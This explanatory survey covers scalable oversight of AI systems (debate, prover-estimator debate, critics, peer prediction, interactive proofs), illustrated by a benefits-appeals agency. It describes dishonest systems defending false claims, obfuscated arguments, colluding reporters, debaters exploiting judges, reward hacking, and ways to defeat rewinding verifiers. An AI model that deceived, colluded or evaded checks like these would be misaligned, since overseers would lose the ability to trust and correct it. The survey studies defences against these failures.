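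Debate can also fail when the panel cannot follow the dispute. If the systems disagree about a statistical pattern in thousands of appeals, the doctors may pick whichever system sounds more convincing. The second system is also rewarded for winning even if the denial was right, which gives it an incentive to exaggerate the importance of a weak letter. The 2018 proposal assumes that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

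### Obfuscated arguments

Narrowing a dispute can keep it manageable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems arguing about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The argument moves to a single step in that function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed, which is all the judge has to check.

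This method works only if the honest system can find the flaw. Suppose a dishonest system claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and factoring is so slow that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it had arisen in debate experiments.

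Prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The first system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and the second, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim into smaller ones. The estimator gives probabilities for those. The prover gains if the new probabilities show that the old estimate was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

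In the prime number example, suppose one of the ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1, and after another split the error is about 0.01. Rewards are proportional to the error, so the prover gains very little from an argument whose flaw it cannot locate.

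The price is that some true arguments also fail. The protocol requires a stable argument, which means that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where a lower $\rho$ means a more stable argument. If a grant rests on one decisive letter, $\rho$ is 1. If the claimant has to meet 20 conditions and an error about any of them would overturn the grant, $\rho$ is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider the claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, $\rho$ is 4.

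They prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. Against a good enough estimator, a prover that gives the right answer to a share $s$ of questions can expect no more than

$$\frac{s}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The margin $\eta$ shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable, so the protocol rejects true arguments that it cannot distinguish from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, but a claimant whose valid case needs 20 steps could lose her benefits.

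The rewards also shrink quickly with depth, so training needs roughly $\rho^d$ debates before it receives a useful signal. At a depth of 3, this means 64 debates if $\rho$ is 4 and 8,000 if $\rho$ is 20. Each round can split a claim into only a few subclaims, because the estimator's computation grows quickly with their number. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but uses the correct answers to construct it, so training would have to find one some other way. The guarantee covers average rewards, not every individual verdict. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem's definition of stability.

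For the benefits agency, the most important assumption is that both systems have the same file. An estimator with only the summary could estimate that 10% of such files contain a contrary letter, but a prover with the full file could identify exactly when that estimate was too low. The protocol deals with flaws that are hard for both systems to find, so an agency that gave the records to only one of them would still have the informed oversight problem.

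### AI critics

A simpler arrangement has one system propose an answer and another criticise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, which was free to agree, gave its own opinion, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was the same judge hearing only the strong model. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

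| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

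In the three pairs that improved, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones. Elasky and colleagues think a pair improves only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after receiving a critique. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement.

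The judges in this experiment could see the whole problem, so the experiment did not test whether critics expose evidence hidden from a judge. Hidden evidence might be easier to expose to the benefits panel, because the critic can point to a page. Suppose a critic finds 80% of the month's 500 omissions from the earlier example, and wrongly reports an omission in 5% of the other summaries. The panel would find 400 omissions by checking 875 pages, which would take about 15 hours at a minute per page.

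The critic may report omissions that do not exist. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described problems that were not there. The agency could reward the critic only for omissions that a reviewer confirms, but the critic would then have less reason to look once omissions became rare, as in the solver–auditor game.

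### Trials with people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early trials of debate, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make people more accurate on questions about long stories. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone.

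Elasky and colleagues note that some of the gains in the earlier trials may have come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. That would be a weakness in a general method for supervising very capable systems. But a panel that reads only summaries mainly needs somebody to retrieve the missing evidence, so the trials with hidden texts are the most relevant and the most encouraging for this purpose.

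Carro and colleagues ran new trials with 507 people and several AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, making three statements of up to 100 words for each side. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
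| People, debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Of these changes, only the gains for individual people, for groups judging the debated question, and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Debate helped people overcome false beliefs, but 57.6% is not far above chance, and a benefits panel would need to do much better. Adding judges did not reliably help the AI models. In panels made up of copies of one model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. In more varied panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave it up more often.

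The single adviser in this trial argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, so it was wrong half the time. Real AI systems choose their own answers and are usually right, which makes them harder to improve on. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the AAAI conference, tested this situation. Its 106 participants each received 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then did about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half the participants also received research suggestions from the same model.

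People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, and people without them 74%. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every AI answer. After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A doctor who skims a file and misses the specialist's letter could become more confident in a wrong denial for the same reason.

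In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people and an older model, the AI alone was right 75% of the time. People who could question it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. The experiment did not test longer debates, and the participants were not experts in the subjects. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten an advanced model that chose its own answer and explained it to human judges. The benefits agency could reduce the bias by not telling the panel which side of a debate the agency's system had taken.

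Some researchers have trained models on the results of debates. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics problems, though the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) also uses a weaker judge, which stays fixed while the strong model trains. It reports that debate led to less reward hacking (raising a score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

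### When the gap in ability grows

Debate has to keep working as AI systems become much more capable than their judges. Engels and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of 11. They had models of different strengths play four games that imitate oversight, then estimated how well a chain of overseers would do if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which would then check the next.

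| Game | Oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time. Success rates generally fall as the gap grows, and debate's rate approaches 50%.

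More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on most of the question sets, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. This suggests an agency should put its effort into the judge. But the experiment used models from 2025 or earlier that were instructed, not trained, to argue a side, and training might have made them more misleading.

### Peer prediction

Debate needs a judge, but an agency can also score AI systems by comparing their reports. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. The method can encourage honesty even when nobody knows the right answer.

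Suppose two AI systems read each file separately and report whether it contains a contrary letter. The agency knows that 10% of files do, and that each system notices such a letter 80% of the time and never imagines one. If system A has noticed a letter, there is an 80% chance that system B has too. If A has noticed nothing, the chance is only about 1.7%. The agency converts A's report into one of these two predictions and gives it a Brier score against B's report. If B is honest, A's average penalties are:

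| What A noticed | Penalty for an honest report | Penalty for a false report |
|---|---|---|
| A letter | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| No letter | 0.02 | 0.63 |

A does best by being honest, and the agency never has to open the file. But if both systems always report no letter, the penalty falls to 0.0003, compared with an average of about 0.03 when both are honest. Two systems trained together could easily learn to do this.

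Under a remedy that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013, the agency rewards two systems for agreeing on the same file and subtracts the rate at which their reports agree across different files. Two systems that always report "no letter" agree 100% of the time on both the same file and different files, so they earn nothing. Honest systems agree about 97% of the time on the same file and 85% of the time across different files, so they earn about 0.12.

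The method still rewards the two systems for relying on any signal they share. For example, both might report a letter whenever a file is unusually long. Copies of one model will also tend to miss the same letters. The agency would therefore do better to pair systems from different developers and check a few of their reports against full files.

### Proofs that need few expert judgements

Debate assumes that the two systems are about equally able and that one of them argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses interactive proofs to try to avoid both assumptions. In an interactive proof, a weaker verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, using questions designed so that a false claim will probably fail.

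No such method can work efficiently for every task that relies on expert judgement. If the result depends on a million expert answers all being right, the verifier must check every one. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that researchers have avoided this limit by assuming either an honest opponent, as in debate, or a robust task. A task is robust if changing a small share $\varepsilon$ of the expert answers would not change the result. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

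*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster protocol for robust tasks. The AI system sets out the answers it claims an expert would give to every question and how they lead to its result. The verifier checks that the result follows, then asks the real expert a random sample of the questions. Because the task is robust, a wrong result means that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the claimed answers are wrong, so a modest sample will probably include one. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, 29 random questions leave less than a 5% chance of missing every wrong answer, whether the task has a thousand questions or a million.

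A dishonest system could try to adapt its answers to the questions it has already heard. The verifier prevents this by saving a copy of the system's state and restoring it before each question, so the system cannot remember the earlier ones. The guarantee then holds however capable the system is, unless it can store notes somewhere the verifier does not restore.

In an experiment, the verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for tasks containing up to 67 million of them, and the chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The "expert" was a small program that recognises handwritten digits, and the tasks were simple majority votes. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated such a vote by sampling, without a proof. The protocol becomes useful when later steps depend on earlier answers.

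One proposal is to use opposing AI systems to check an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. Someone would first have to write the task as an exact procedure, with questions for the expert and rules for combining the answers. The procedure would also have to be robust to wrong answers, and this requirement is a serious problem for finding omissions. If one letter in a 600-page file decides an appeal, one wrong answer about a single page changes the result, and the doctor reviewing the appeal would have to check essentially the whole file.

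Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes. In their example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks randomly chosen ones against the records. One failed check is enough to reject the claim. Acceptance takes many passes, because each is only weak evidence. If there are $J$ requirements and the organiser checks correctly with probability $c$, a false claim passes a check with probability at most

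$$\bar{q} = 1 - \frac{c}{J}$$

Each pass multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar{q}$, and the organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim is then at most $\delta$, whatever the AI system says. With 100 requirements, 90% reliable checks and a $\delta$ of 5%, acceptance takes more than 300 passes. A true claim must also pass all of those checks, and if a mistake can make a check fail, its guaranteed chance of acceptance is close to zero. For a claim that none of 600 pages contains contrary evidence, the formula gives about 2,000 checks, so reading the file once would be quicker.

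Nobody has yet tested the protocol with people. In a looser version with AI models on both sides, a stronger model defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions. The weaker model accepted 6.1% of them, or 9.1% when the stronger model was told that its verifier was smaller and instructed to be convincing. On a harder exam, with no instruction to deceive, the same weaker model accepted 32% of wrong first answers and only 25% of right ones. These results suggest that questioning an AI system without prescribed checks can fail when the subject is too hard for the questioner. They do not test the protocol's guarantee, because the verifiers did not use its random checks or evidence threshold.

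The agency would therefore do best to use the protocol for claims that can be verified with only a few checks, such as the claim that a summary mentions every letter in the records office's index. The protocol could not establish that those letters entitle the claimant to benefits, because Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements from their guarantees.
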